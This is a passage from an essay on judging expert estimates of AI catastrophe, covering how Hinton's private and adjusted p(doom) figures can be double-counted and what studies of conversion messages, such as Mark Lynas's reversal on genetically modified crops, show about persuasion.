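The outsider has now counted the colleagues' estimates twice, once as part of Hinton's figure and once separately. In the final average, each colleague's estimate has five times the weight of Hinton's original estimate. The outsider should either use the 16% alone or average the four original estimates, which gives the same result.

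If all four people adjusted in this way, each would report 16%, and an outsider would think they agreed exactly, even though one privately thought catastrophe about as likely as not and the others thought it unlikely. Experts who want to be useful to others should therefore give both their private and adjusted figures, as Hinton did.

Shah's 10% matched the bottom of Hinton's usual range, but Hinton's estimate before allowing for other people's views is more than five times as high.

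Published lists of p(doom) figures rarely give readers enough information to resolve this. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, warns on its own list that many of the figures have no time horizon. Some of Hinton's figures have one and others don't. In 2025 Digital Watch reported his estimate as a 20% chance of catastrophe within 20 years, which is more specific than 20% with no deadline.

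### What a convert's story does to an audience

*Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, 2019) tested how much a reversal moved 727 American adults, which is a separate question from how much a reversal should move people. The study used a 2013 talk by Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who helped lead the campaign against genetically modified crops and later came to support them.

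The researchers cut the talk into three videos and randomly assigned each participant to watch one. In the plain 90-second version, Lynas listed the benefits of the crops, such as a reduced need for insecticide. In the second, which was almost the same length, he described his old beliefs as myths and gave the same benefits in reply. The third, more than twice as long, added his account of how he changed his mind. He had accepted the science on climate change, noticed that he was rejecting it on crops, and gone back to read the research.

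Lyons and colleagues found no clear sign that people trust a speaker more for admitting he was wrong. On a seven-point credibility scale, Lynas scored 0.02 points higher in the short conversion video than in the plain one, and 0.13 points higher in the long one. Both differences were small enough to be chance. But viewers of either conversion video rated his arguments 0.28 points stronger, also out of seven, than viewers of the plain one did. The long explanation raised these ratings no more than the short one. People who rated the arguments as stronger also had more favourable attitudes to the crops.

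The effect on attitudes was small. In the statistical model, the stronger-seeming arguments account for a gain of about 0.15 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.75. Weak effects in the other direction bring the total gain down to about 0.08 for the short conversion video and 0.13 for the long one.

The study can't show that the conversion itself made the difference. In both conversion videos, the speaker raised objections and answered them, which is known to persuade better than a one-sided case. Lyons and colleagues didn't test a speaker who answered the same objections without ever having believed them. In an article from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Lyons credited "the two-sided nature of the conversion message."

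The finding on credibility is also uncertain. When the researchers asked whether Lynas had changed his mind, 54% of those who saw the plain video said yes, as did just over 90% of the others. If being a convert makes a speaker more credible, the comparison would have captured only about 38% of the benefit. Participants also reported their attitudes before they rated the arguments, so some may have called the arguments strong because they already agreed with the conclusion.

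In *Re-Routing Persuasion*, Conlin, Kumble and colleagues later tested conversion messages on American adults who had not been vaccinated against COVID-19. Compared with one-sided messages, the conversion messages improved attitudes to the vaccine but didn't directly reduce resistance to getting it. A convert's story may therefore change what people think more than what they do, at least when they have already made a firm choice.

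The experiment with Lynas suggests a problem with screening off. Viewers heard the same benefits in every video but judged the case stronger when it came with a change of mind. Similarly, an outsider who hears Hinton's story and then checks his argument may think they are judging only the argument, when the story has already improved their opinion of it. They would then count the reversal twice, once as testimony and once in their assessment of the reasons. Reading the argument before learning who accepted it would help, but few people can now do that with Hinton.

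Campaigners for genetically modified food can also cite a scientific consensus that it is safe. Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, found that telling psychology students about this consensus made them more likely to agree with it. There is no such consensus on whether people can control advanced AI, which may be one reason famous converts feature so heavily in the public debate.
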